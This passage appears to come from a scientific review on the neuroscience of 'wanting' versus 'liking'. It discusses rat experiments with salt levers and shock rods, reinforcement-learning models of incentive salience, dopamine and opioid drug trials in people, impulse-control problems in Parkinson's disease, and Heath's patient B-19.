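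The result fits an idea about motivation that Berridge traces to the psychologist Dalbir Bindra and to Frederick Toates. Bindra suggested in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the attraction of its reward. Toates added in the 1980s that the strength of this attraction depends on the animal's current bodily state.

A depleted rat needs salt, so "wanting" was also a better guide to its own good than memory. Zhang and colleagues distinguish decision utility from remembered utility, which is how good or bad an outcome was in the past. The salt lever's decision utility became positive while the remembered utility of salt was still negative. Someone who knew only how the rats had reacted to salt before would have misjudged both what they would do next and what they needed.

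The evidence that dopamine caused this change is less direct. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a marker of recent neural activity. Depleted rats that saw the salt lever had about 18 times the normal level of Fos in parts of the nucleus accumbens, and over five times the normal level in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Depletion without the lever raised Fos less and in fewer places. But Fos does not show whether dopamine was released, and the researchers did not test whether blocking dopamine would keep the rats away from the lever. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* provides more specific evidence from recordings of dopamine neurons. Their activity fell below its usual level when rats in a normal state tasted salt, but after sodium depletion it rose even higher than it had for sugar. Those recordings measured the response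 to the taste of salt, not to a cue for it.

### A rod that gives electric shocks

To separate "wanting" from "liking", researchers needed rats to pursue something that stayed unpleasant when they reached it. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) produced this behaviour by stimulating the central amygdala. They used a virus to make neurons there sensitive to light, then implanted optical fibres to activate them with a laser. Control rats received a virus that did not make the neurons respond to light.

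In one experiment, this stimulation largely determined which of two rewards rats pursued. Rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. For some rats the laser came on with the sugar, and for others with the cocaine. By the fourth day, the rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 per cent of the time, while control rats chose the two rewards about equally.

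In another experiment, a metal rod about nine centimetres long stuck out into the rat's box and gave a shock when touched. The laser switched on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then stayed as far away as they could for the rest of the 20-minute session. Many pushed bedding towards it, a normal defence against a threat.

Rats with working stimulation touched the rod an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and got a shock each time. They flinched and pulled away just as the controls did, but typically came back within seconds or minutes. On any given day, about two thirds of them also chewed or nibbled the rod, which no control rat ever did, and so got shocks to the mouth.

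The researchers then put a large block between each of five stimulated rats and the rod, hiding it from view. All five climbed over. Each time a rat touched the rod, the researchers put it back on the other side, and the rats climbed over about five times in 15 minutes. Control rats crossed once or not at all. In a separate box without the rod, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. They poked over three times as often for this sound as for one they had heard in their home cage.

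When the researchers left the laser off for a day, the rats touched the rod at least once and almost stopped chewing it after the first shock. Seven of eight touched it less than half as often as on the last day with the laser, and the rats pushed bedding at it for the first time. They could evidently still recognise the rod as a threat, and most of their attraction to it depended on the laser being on at the time.

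Warlow and colleagues argue that this may be the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" without "liking". They did not measure "liking" of the rod, because the facial test works only for tastes, but they infer its absence from three other findings. First, the rats flinched at every shock. Second, in an earlier experiment, the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their "liking" reactions to it. Third, when the laser came on during a tone that predicted an unavoidable shock through the floor, the rats later froze for longer at the tone, which is hard to explain if stimulation makes whatever accompanies it pleasant.

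Stimulation might still have dulled the pain, since the amygdala helps regulate it. The three rats that worked hardest for the laser alone chewed the rod for about 140 seconds on average, compared with 31 seconds for rats that would not work for the laser. The researchers accept that these three may have felt less pain in the mouth. Partial pain relief could explain why a rat tolerated the rod, but not why it climbed over a block to get back to it.

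Of 29 rats, 22 showed no robust interest in touching a metal spout that only switched on the laser, so they were probably not putting up with the shocks because the stimulation itself was pleasant. The laser also didn't attract rats to a nearly identical rod with no current in it. The painful shock seems to have been part of what made the electrified rod attractive, perhaps because the stimulation strengthens an existing motivational response and has little effect when the object is neutral.

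The rats were strongly attracted to the rod that shocked them, but they didn't necessarily "want" the pain. They sniffed at the rod closely and sometimes held a paw back from it, as if trying to avoid a shock, before getting too close. Their attraction to an object that hurt them is enough to separate "wanting" from "liking". It also makes approach a very misleading measure of how good the rod was for these rats.

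The link to dopamine is again indirect, because the laser activated many types of neurons in the amygdala. Fos rose to several times the control level in the ventral tegmental area, as one would expect if the stimulation also activated dopamine neurons. *Wanting what hurts*, a 2025 follow-up, found that stimulating only central amygdala neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to attract rats to the rod. Dopamine normally acts on these neurons, but the laser activates them directly, so the result does not show that dopamine is necessary.

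### How a cue acquires its learned value

The salt experiment matters for theories of dopamine because a standard account of learning predicts that the depleted rats should at first have stayed away from the lever. On this account, the value of a situation is the total reward that an animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(sₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, such as the appearance of a lever, and rₜ is the reward at that time, which is negative if the outcome is bad. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away adds 0.81 to the present value. When the future is uncertain, V is the average over the possible futures.

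The animal does not know V at first and has to estimate it from experience. At each step it compares its estimate with the reward it gets plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The difference is the reward prediction error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The animal then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new information, by adding αδₜ to V(sₜ).

Suppose salt water is worth −1.3 to a normal rat, the figure Zhang and colleagues use in a simulation, and α is 0.1. For simplicity, this example treats the lever and the salt that follows it as one step, with nothing afterwards. The lever starts with a value of 0, so the first taste produces an error of −1.3 and the lever's value falls to −0.13. The second error is −1.17, which brings the value to about −0.25. After 50 pairings the value is about −1.29 and the error is almost zero.

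Now the rat becomes short of sodium, and salt would be worth, say, +1. The stored value is still −1.29, because the rat hasn't tasted salt since the change. The rat should therefore back away when the lever comes out. With these numbers, it would take eight more tastes of salt for the stored value to rise above zero. The real rats approached the lever the first time it appeared after they became short of sodium, before tasting salt again.

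### Adding the body's state

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to calculate a cue's pull that does not wait for new learning. They leave the learned value V as it is and add a factor, κ (kappa), for the animal's current state. The incentive salience of a cue, written with a tilde to distinguish it from the learned value, is then:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

The term r̃(rₜ, κ) is the reward the cue is about to bring, adjusted for the animal's state. Zhang and colleagues either multiply the reward by κ, giving κrₜ, or add the logarithm of κ, giving rₜ + log κ. In both versions, κ is positive, and a κ of 1 leaves the learned value unchanged. Hunger might raise κ for food to 2, and a large meal might lower it to 0.2.

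Multiplication works well when a state makes a good thing better or worse. It cannot account for the salt lever, because a negative learned value multiplied by any positive number is still negative. The table starts from a learned value of −1.3 and uses natural logarithms.

| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1.3) | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.60 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
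| 4 | −5.20 | +0.09 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

With multiplication, a strong salt appetite would make the lever more repulsive, and a small κ could only bring its value close to zero. With addition, the lever's value becomes positive as soon as κ rises above about 3.7.

A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of the outcomes. Suppose three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 makes the worst solution the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, so the least bad solution becomes the most attractive. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what happens when a bodily state changes the value of a whole group of outcomes.

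The model describes the salt result but doesn't really explain it. Zhang and colleagues use addition when the value changes sign and multiplication otherwise, so someone has to know whether the sign will change before choosing the equation. The equation also doesn't explain why sodium depletion should raise κ for the salt lever but leave it at 1 for the sugar lever, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* instead treats the usefulness of a food as dependent on the animal's state, so it can turn negative when the animal has too much. That seems more promising for salt, because the change of sign would follow from the animal's needs.

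Zhang and colleagues have better support for the multiplying version, from an experiment with amphetamine, which increases dopamine. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and that the second led to sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the learned values of the cues are 0.9 and 1. A κ of 2 doubles the second cue's value to 2 but leaves the first cue's at 0.9, because no reward comes straight after the first cue. So if amphetamine raises κ, it should strengthen the response to the second cue in particular.

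Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue. After amphetamine, their responses shifted towards the second cue from the first time it appeared, while their response to the sugar did not change. The same shift occurred in rats that had received repeated high doses a month earlier. The argument depends on the assumption that rats "want" the second cue more. Some independent evidence supports this, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often while that cue was on.

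### Does dopamine teach or motivate?

Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts and dips in dopamine activity carry the prediction error δ. Dopamine neurons often respond to an unexpected reward at first, and later to the cue that predicts it. In *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, McClure, Daw and Montague extended this account to "wanting". They proposed that the error signal both teaches an animal to predict rewards and influences which action it takes. According to Zhang and colleagues, McClure's group treated a cue's incentive salience as its learned value V. In 2012 Wise, who had proposed the anhedonia hypothesis 30 years earlier, similarly argued that past experience with a food or drug establishes today's craving for it.

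The salt experiment rules out the idea that "wanting" is only a stored value, because the lever would then have repelled the depleted rats until they had tasted salt again. The shock rod result is also hard to explain this way. If a learning signal had made the rod seem valuable, the rats should have been attracted to the harmless rod too, and the effect should have lasted for more than a few touches after the laser was turned off.

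But rats may store more than a single value. An animal with a model of its surroundings remembers what leads to what and can work out how good an outcome would be now. The salt rats could have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste and then judged that taste by their current needs. Researchers call this calculation model-based and the use of a stored value model-free. Zhang and colleagues note that Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan had proposed a model-based system that can revise the value of a goal before the animal tastes it again.

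Robinson and Berridge agree with this reply that the rats must have used a memory of the salty taste, separate from their memory of how unpleasant it was. But they doubt that the rats consulted an ordinary map of goals and their values, because rats that rely on such a map often need to taste an outcome again before they act on a change in its value. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and then acquired an aversion to the sugar water. They behaved as if they did not know about the aversion until they tasted the sugar water again.

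Zhang and colleagues also point out that "wanting" comes and goes with the cue. When researchers inject amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, a sugar cue lasting about half a minute triggers a burst of lever-pressing that fades once the cue ends, even though the drug is still in the brain. A rat that had worked out that sugar was worth more would presumably go on valuing it between cues. This is good reason to think a cue adds something to a calm calculation of worth, although a model that recalculated values only when a cue appeared could produce the same pattern.

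The model-based reply also makes it harder to decide what dopamine does. If some other part of the brain recalculates the lever's value, the prediction error will be positive when the lever appears, because something good has unexpectedly become likely. A burst of dopamine at that moment would fit both accounts.

When a lever comes out shortly before a food pellet drops into a cup, some rats run to the lever and gnaw it, and others run to the cup. Researchers call the first group sign-trackers and the second goal-trackers. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers treat the lever itself as attractive.

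Flagel and colleagues (*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, 2011) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while sign-trackers and goal-trackers learned that a lever signalled a food pellet. In sign-trackers, the release shifted from the pellet to the lever, as the prediction-error account predicts. It did not shift in goal-trackers, although they also learned the connection. The researchers then trained rats under a drug that blocks dopamine and tested them without it. Goal-trackers went to the food cup as usual, so they had learned despite the drug, but sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever.

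An animal can therefore learn that a cue predicts food without the usual dopamine signal, which is evidence against the view that all such learning depends on it. The result supports Berridge's view that dopamine makes cues attractive. It does not support the stronger claim that dopamine has no part in learning, because blocking dopamine during training had an effect that lasted after the drug was gone. On this evidence, dopamine seems both to help the animal learn which cues are attractive and to adjust how strongly those cues attract it at a given moment.

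Being a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker also doesn't permanently determine which cues attract a rat. Robinson and Berridge had screened most of their rats in a similar test, and once the rats were short of sodium, the salt lever attracted goal-trackers as much as sign-trackers.

Under either account, dopamine does not directly measure how much an animal values an outcome. If dopamine signals prediction error, it measures surprise, so a rat that fully expects a large reward will show little response when the reward arrives. If it signals incentive salience, it reflects a momentary pull, which may far exceed the value the animal has learned to expect.

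### "Liking" as an early estimate

None of these equations explains where the reward, r, comes from. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that "liking" is the brain's first guess at the reward rather than the reward itself, although the pleasant taste of sugar seems to be what the rat is learning to predict.

Food is his main example. An animal needs nutrition to survive, but digestion is slow, and the animal does many other things in the meantime, so it has trouble learning which action led to the benefit. A sweet taste arrives at once and usually means that nutrition will follow. If the animal treats the taste as a provisional reward, it can quickly learn which actions lead to food, and correct the guess later if the food turns out to be worthless.

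Dayan borrows the mathematics from reinforcement learning, the study of how computer programs can learn from rewards. Programmers often add extra rewards along the way to speed up learning, a technique called shaping, but these can have unintended effects. In a well-known example, a simulated bicycle that earned extra reward for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles. Andrew Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. It gives each situation a provisional value, φ, and adds only the change in φ to the prediction error:

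δₜ = r(sₜ) + [φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)] + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Dayan leaves out the discount factor here, which amounts to setting γ to 1. The bicycle can no longer gain by going in circles, because decreases in φ cancel the increases by the time it returns to where it started.

In Dayan's simulation, an animal has a 30 per cent chance of finding a tasty piece of food. If it does, digestion delivers a reward of 1 after ten steps, so the starting situation is worth 0.3. Without shaping, the animal learns this value slowly, because the effect of the reward has to pass back through every step between digestion and eating.

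Now let φ rise from 0 to 1 when the animal tastes the morsel, and fall back to 0 when the digestive reward arrives. The first time the animal finds the food, all its learned values are 0, and the taste produces an immediate error of +1. The animal can learn straight away that the starting situation is promising. When the digestive reward of 1 arrives, the −1 from the fall in φ cancels it, so there is no further error and the animal isn't credited twice for the same food.

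If the food is sweet but has no nutritional value, φ still rises by 1 at the taste. When φ falls again, no reward offsets the fall, so the error is −1. Over many meals this error moves back to earlier moments, and V after the taste becomes −1, which cancels the φ of +1. The taste is as pleasant as before, but the animal has learned that the food is worth nothing. The correction can take time. In one of Dayan's simulations, where φ fades before digestion is complete, the value of the starting situation rises quickly, dips for a couple of hundred trials and then recovers.

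Dayan's proposal fits the finding that rats without dopamine "like" sugar but never seek it. It holds that "liking" affects behaviour through dopamine, so without dopamine the provisional reward would be present but could not affect what the rats do. The salt experiment also fits, because sodium takes time to reach the body's tissues and it would be useful for salt to taste good as soon as an animal needs it. The shock rod fits less easily, since rats' attraction to it does not seem to come from any estimate of its worth, early or late.

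Evidence also suggests that the gut matters as much as Dayan's account requires. Researchers can separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one into its stomach. Dayan concludes from such experiments that overeating depends more on the gut's assessment of food than on how good the food tastes. Signals from the gut reach the dopamine system through the vagus nerve, so nutrition could affect "wanting" without changing "liking". This supports the idea that animals track something beyond taste, but it is not direct evidence that the brain uses "liking" to calculate φ.

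If Dayan is right, "liking" is evidence of value and not value itself. A rat's facial reaction to sugar would be an early estimate of the sugar's value, usually fair but open to correction. An opioid injection that doubles the reaction would change the estimate without changing the value. To learn how good the sugar was for the rat, an observer would have to find out what happened after the rat swallowed it.

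But Dayan's account of what "liking" is for leaves open whether pleasure is good in itself. In his food example, long-run worth means nutrition, because the animal needs it to survive. Someone who enjoys a diet drink gets no nutrition from it, so on this account their pleasure is a mistaken forecast. They may reply that they never wanted the calories and drank it only for the pleasure.

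## People given drugs or electrodes that act on dopamine and opioids

People, unlike rats, can say what they want and how much they enjoy it, so most human research on wanting and liking relies on asking them. But drug studies in people are much less precise than those in rats. Researchers can put a droplet of an opioid into a rat's hotspot, but a person usually swallows a pill, and the drug reaches every part of the brain that has the right receptors. Human results are therefore likely to be messy even if the human brain works exactly as a rat's does.

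### Less dopamine, the same pleasure

Wise had concluded from his experiments on rats that pimozide removed the pleasure of rewards. In 1997 Brauer and de Wit gave healthy volunteers a high dose of pimozide and reported that it did not block the euphoria of amphetamine. Robinson and Berridge count this among several human experiments in which suppressing dopamine reduced wanting but not liking.

The brain makes dopamine from two amino acids in food. Marco Leyton and colleagues at McGill University can lower a person's dopamine for a few hours with a drink that contains other amino acids but not those two. People then feel less desire for more of a drug such as cocaine, but rate its pleasure as highly as before. Anselme and Robinson (2015) report in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* that when researchers measure dopamine instead of changing it, its levels correlate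 more closely with how much people say they want a reward than with how pleasant they say it is.

These treatments remove far less dopamine than the toxin did in Berridge's rats. Pleasure may need less dopamine than desire does, so a small drop would reduce only desire and a larger one would reduce both. Parkinson's disease is a better test because it destroys dopamine neurons. Robinson and Berridge report that patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about those and other rewards. The disease usually damages the dopamine supply less in the nucleus accumbens than in the dorsal striatum, so these patients probably still had a fair amount of dopamine in the accumbens. But the rats had lost nearly all their dopamine in both places and still "liked" sugar. Together, these results are good evidence that the pleasure of a sweet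 taste needs very little dopamine.

### Music

Dopamine seems to affect how much people enjoy music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 healthy people levodopa (L-dopa) to raise their dopamine in one session, risperidone to block their dopamine receptors in another, and an inactive lactose pill in a third. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which they had been given in each session.

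According to *Dopamine Modulates Reward Experiences Elicited by Music*, a news release from the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, the sessions were at least a week apart. Participants heard their own favourite songs and ten others, by singers such as Katy Perry and Taylor Swift. They rated their pleasure as they listened, gave each song an overall rating, and said how much of their own money they would pay for it. The researchers also recorded the electrical activity of the skin, which changes with emotional arousal.

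Compared with the lactose pill, levodopa increased people's pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it again, and risperidone reduced both. Risperidone also made people less able to feel chills, the shivers that some listeners get at the best moments of a song. If dopamine produced only "wanting", the drugs should have changed how much people would pay for the songs but not how much they enjoyed them.

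Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors and can cause drowsiness, which may make a song less enjoyable, but this doesn't explain why levodopa had the opposite effect. A better objection is that both drugs may have changed how strongly people reacted to anything exciting. When participants won or lost money in a separate task, their skin response was also larger under levodopa and smaller under risperidone. But reacting more strongly to a favourite song may be a large part of enjoying it more.

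Someone who thinks dopamine produces only "wanting" could also argue that much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipation. A sip of milkshake is over quickly, but a song builds to its chorus, and listeners who know it look forward to what comes next. If dopamine strengthens that anticipation, and people enjoy anticipating, levodopa could make a song more pleasant without affecting the core "liking" reaction.

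A brain-imaging experiment by Salimpoor and colleagues gives some support to the argument from anticipation. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* (Ning, Wen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the experiment. Eight people listened to music they loved while a PET scanner detected dopamine release in their brains. Release in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, was associated with anticipating the music. But release in the nucleus accumbens was associated with hearing it, which is when "liking" should be strongest. The argument also makes the theory hard to test, because someone could use it to explain away any pleasure that increases with dopamine.

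The lead researcher, Laura Ferreri, has a simpler explanation, which is that dopamine may play a different role in abstract pleasures than in the pleasure of food. If she is right, the rat experiments are a poor guide to a large part of what people value. Nobody can repeat the music experiment in rats with a measure of "liking", because the facial test works only for tastes.

### Blocking dopamine or opioids in healthy people

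Two trials, one in Zurich and one in Vienna, compared 400 milligrams of amisulpride, which blocks the D2 and D3 types of dopamine receptor, with 50 milligrams of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. If dopamine controlled wanting and opioids controlled liking, amisulpride should have reduced only wanting and naltrexone only liking. But in rats, opioids acting at many brain sites increase eating without increasing "liking", so naltrexone might well reduce wanting too.

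*Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 37 people who took naltrexone, 40 who took amisulpride and 39 who took a placebo in the Zurich trial. An hour after taking the pill, participants lay in a brain scanner and rated how much they wanted to have, and how much they liked, each of 40 everyday objects, such as batteries, candles and a game of pick-up sticks. They then played a game in which they won half of the objects to take home, and rated all 40 again.

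Naltrexone lowered wanting but not liking, and amisulpride had no significant effect on either. The drop in wanting was only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale and just reached statistical significance. The researchers had no ratings from before people took the pills, so the naltrexone group may have wanted the objects slightly less to begin with.

The scans showed that while people judged how much they wanted an object, naltrexone strengthened the link between activity in the striatum and activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. The drug may have helped this region restrain desire. But the change in connectivity did not statistically explain the lower ratings, and Soutschek and colleagues warn against treating it as the cause of those ratings.

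The Vienna trial, reported in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020), came closer to the rat experiments by giving people real rewards and measuring effort and facial reactions as well as ratings. Of 131 participants, 42 took amisulpride, 44 naltrexone and 45 a placebo. The rewards were sips of milk with more or less chocolate flavour, and strokes on the forearm from an experimenter of the same sex, at speeds that people find more or less pleasant.

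On each trial, participants learned which reward was on offer, rated how much they wanted it and squeezed a handle. The harder they squeezed, the better their chance of getting it. If they missed it, they got the reward they had ranked lowest beforehand. They then rated how much they liked what they received. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown and the one that raises the corners of the mouth in a smile.

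Neither drug changed ratings of wanting or liking in Vienna, but both made people squeeze less hard for food. The table gives average ratings from Zurich on a scale of 0 to 10 and average effort from Vienna as a percentage of each person's strongest squeeze.

| Measure | Placebo | Naltrexone | Amisulpride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting an object (Zurich) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Liking an object (Zurich) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
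| Effort for chocolate milk (Vienna) | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Effort for a stroke on the arm (Vienna) | 76 | 74 | 78 |

The results on effort for food suggest that dopamine and opioids both contribute to motivation, as they do in rats. They don't show that amisulpride reduced "wanting" in particular. If Salamone is right that dopamine makes animals readier to work, people on amisulpride would also squeeze less hard for food, even if it attracted them as much as ever. Neither account explains why the drugs had no clear effect on people's effort for a stroke on the arm.

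The facial reactions give some support to the idea that opioids matter for "liking". People on the placebo used the smiling muscle more while receiving rewards they liked more. Those on amisulpride did so less strongly, and in those on naltrexone the pattern reversed. This difference was not statistically significant after Korb and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but a second kind of analysis supported it. Like naltrexone, amisulpride made people frown more when they learned that food was on offer, so it may have reduced the pleasure of looking forward to the food.

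Other human evidence on opioids is just as mixed. Korb and colleagues cite an experiment in which naloxone, another opioid blocker, reduced the pleasure men took in erotic pictures. They also cite experiments in which drugs that stimulate opioid receptors made people rate the highest-calorie food as more pleasant and like the most attractive faces more. But in *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, a later experiment with strokes on the arm, morphine had no significant effect on effort or facial reactions. Even *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* calls the human evidence on opioids and reward contradictory.

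The rat findings could still hold for people even though naltrexone did not reduce liking ratings in either trial. Naloxone in a rat's hotspot prevented an increase in "liking" but did not reduce normal "liking". If people's brains work the same way, blocking opioids should have little effect on how much they like an ordinary sip of chocolate milk. A drug that increased opioid activity only in the hotspots would be a better test, but no drug taken by mouth does that.

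### What ratings can and cannot show

The Zurich task came from an earlier imaging experiment without drugs. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people for the same ratings of wanting and liking. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so people mostly wanted the things they liked.

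The game lowered people's ratings of wanting for objects they had won and their ratings of liking for objects they had lost. When Soutschek and colleagues repeated the procedure, liking again fell more for lost objects, but winning or losing made no significant difference to wanting. So even the behavioural difference between the two ratings is not very reliable.

Weber and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, the region that contains the nucleus accumbens, followed people's wanting ratings when they were judging how much they wanted an object, and their liking ratings when they were judging how much they liked it. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex followed wanting whichever question people were answering, and activity in the central orbitofrontal cortex followed liking. Interpreting a strong response in the ventral striatum would therefore require knowing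 which question the person was considering. The scans recorded changes in blood flow, which could not show whether dopamine or opioids were involved.

A liking rating in these experiments may measure how much people predict they would enjoy something, rather than pleasure they actually feel. Someone lying in a scanner and looking at a picture of a candle, for example, isn't enjoying its light. Dopamine can affect such predictions.

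In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (2009), Sharot, Shiner and colleagues asked 61 people how happy a holiday in each of 80 places, such as Greece or Thailand, would make them. The participants took a placebo and imagined next year's holiday in half of the places. Then 29 of them took levodopa, the rest took a second placebo, and they all imagined holidays in the remaining places. The next day, when the drug had left their bodies, they rated all the places again. Those who had taken levodopa now expected more happiness from the places they had imagined while on the drug. The larger this increase, the more often they chose those places over others they had originally rated the same. The drug had not made them happier while they imagined the holidays.

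This result makes it harder to treat cognitive wanting as independent of dopamine. Someone who chooses Greece because they expect to be happy there has an ordinary, conscious reason, and in this experiment levodopa had influenced that reason. Sharot and colleagues could not tell whether the drug had raised the expected pleasure directly or had made the places more attractive. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the higher expectations were mistaken.

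Ratings can also change for reasons people are unaware of. In the experiment that showed happy and angry faces too briefly for anyone to notice, participants' ratings of their mood stayed the same, but Anselme and Robinson report that their ratings of the drink changed. After happy faces, thirsty participants rated it more highly than participants who weren't thirsty, and after angry faces their ratings fell. The drink ratings therefore depended partly on the faces, not just on the taste.

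In an experiment that Fischman and Foltin published in 1992, cocaine users could press one button for an injection of cocaine or another for salt water. At the lowest dose, 4 milligrams, the researchers detected no effect on the users' heart or circulation, and the users reported no more effect than from salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them about equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge describe a similar experiment in which opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, although they would not work for a real placebo.

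Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire for the drug. The users might instead have noticed a faint effect when they pressed, then forgotten it or thought it too slight to mention when asked. On either reading, their answers were a poor guide to what they did, but it is much less clear that their behaviour was a good guide to what they valued. Their button presses suggest that they preferred the cocaine, though they would have said that they didn't care.

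Ratings are reasonable evidence of what people consciously feel or expect to feel, but much weaker evidence of core reactions. A higher liking rating could reflect a stronger core reaction, a better mood, a higher expectation or a wish to seem consistent. Facial recordings could help, but adults can smile out of politeness and hide disgust. Anselme and Robinson concede that researchers have not yet shown a full separation, in both directions, between core "wanting" and "liking" and their conscious counterparts.

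An unchanged rating is even weaker evidence that nothing has changed. In the Zurich trial, amisulpride did not change how much people said they wanted the objects. The same people took another test later that day, and Weber, Beck-Schimmer and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, found that amisulpride and naltrexone both weakened the effect of reward cues on behaviour, an effect close to what Berridge means by "wanting". Amisulpride may not have had time to take full effect when people rated the objects. But Soutschek and colleagues note that researchers who change people's dopamine tend to find effects when they measure wanting by behaviour, and weak effects or none when they ask for ratings.

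Leyton's results are an exception, because people in his experiments did report less desire. Perhaps people find it easier to notice a change in their desire for more cocaine than in their desire for a packet of batteries.

### New urges in patients with Parkinson's disease

Much stronger effects occur in people who take dopamine drugs every day for Parkinson's disease. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many patients are treated with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. By one estimate cited by Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges. Some begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. The figure is an upper estimate and covers urges of varying strength, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of these patients become addicted.

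Other patients come to crave levodopa itself. They take far more than prescribed, and some go to several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Researchers have found that the craving can continue while the drug is working, and may be strongest just after a dose, although earlier researchers assumed that these patients were trying to escape the misery of being without it. These patients don't necessarily like the drug more than other patients do.

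Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned such patients in 2006. Patients whose ventral striatum released more dopamine after a dose of levodopa reported a more compulsive desire for the drug, but dopamine release was not related to how much they said they liked the drug. In another experiment, patients with behavioural addictions took levodopa and then looked at pictures related to their addiction. They released more dopamine than other patients on the same drug. Robinson and Berridge think repeated doses have made some patients' dopamine systems more reactive, and that this change is lasting.

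The correlations do not prove that dopamine caused the wanting, and they depend on patients' own descriptions of what they wanted and liked. But this evidence has an advantage over the laboratory trials, because the urges are strong enough to change how people live and show up in behaviour as well as in ratings. They also begin after the patient starts taking a drug that acts on dopamine. This is probably the best human evidence that dopamine can create a new desire.

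Suppose a retired teacher who has never gambled starts taking a dopamine agonist and soon goes to the casino every week. Her new urge predicts what she will do, and someone who infers preferences from behaviour would have to conclude that she now prefers gambling to keeping her savings. But her visits don't show that she enjoys gambling, because people can develop these urges without a matching increase in liking. They also don't show whether she approves of the urge. She may be horrified by it, or she may say that she has finally learned to have fun.

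An urge to gamble may be a patient's own even if a drug produced it. If the same drug gave an apathetic patient back the wish to see her friends, few people would call that wish false. Without treatment, her lack of interest in her friends would also have been partly an effect of her dopamine level. There is no dopamine level at which a person's desires reflect only what she really prefers, so the chemical origin of a desire can't settle whether it is her own. Treating the wish to see friends as the patient's own but not the urge to gamble requires a normative assumption that brain scans can't provide.

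### Heath's patient B-19

In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath, of Tulane University in New Orleans, described the most famous human case, a 24-year-old man he called patient B-19. Heath had implanted electrodes deep in the man's brain, including one in the septal region, close to where Olds and Milner had placed theirs in rats. The case is now notorious because one aim was to make the man, who was gay, attracted to women.

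Heath gave B-19 a device that let him stimulate his own brain for about three hours at a time. In one session he pressed the button some 1,500 times. When the experimenters took the device away, he protested and pleaded to press the button a few more times. Heath reported that the stimulation gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, aroused him sexually and made him want to masturbate. In a second paper, Heath and his colleague Charles Moan described an almost overwhelming euphoria.

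Heath thought the case showed that the electrode produced intense pleasure. Berridge has argued that it may have produced mainly "wanting". On his reading, the stimulation made B-19 want to press again and want sex, but it did not bring him to orgasm or replace sex, and Heath's reports contain little that sounds like B-19 describing great pleasure. Either a strong pleasure or a strong urge could explain both the 1,500 presses and the pleading.

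Heath's statements about pleasure are evidence that B-19 enjoyed the stimulation, and Berridge's argument against this relies partly on what the reports leave out. But the most enthusiastic descriptions are in Heath's words, not B-19's. Heath had theories about the septal region and a treatment to defend, and in 1972 almost everyone assumed that a person who kept pressing the button must be enjoying it. He also didn't ask separately about wanting and liking. The stimulation was probably somewhat pleasant, with an urge to repeat it that was out of proportion to the pleasure, but the surviving descriptions aren't detailed enough to establish that.

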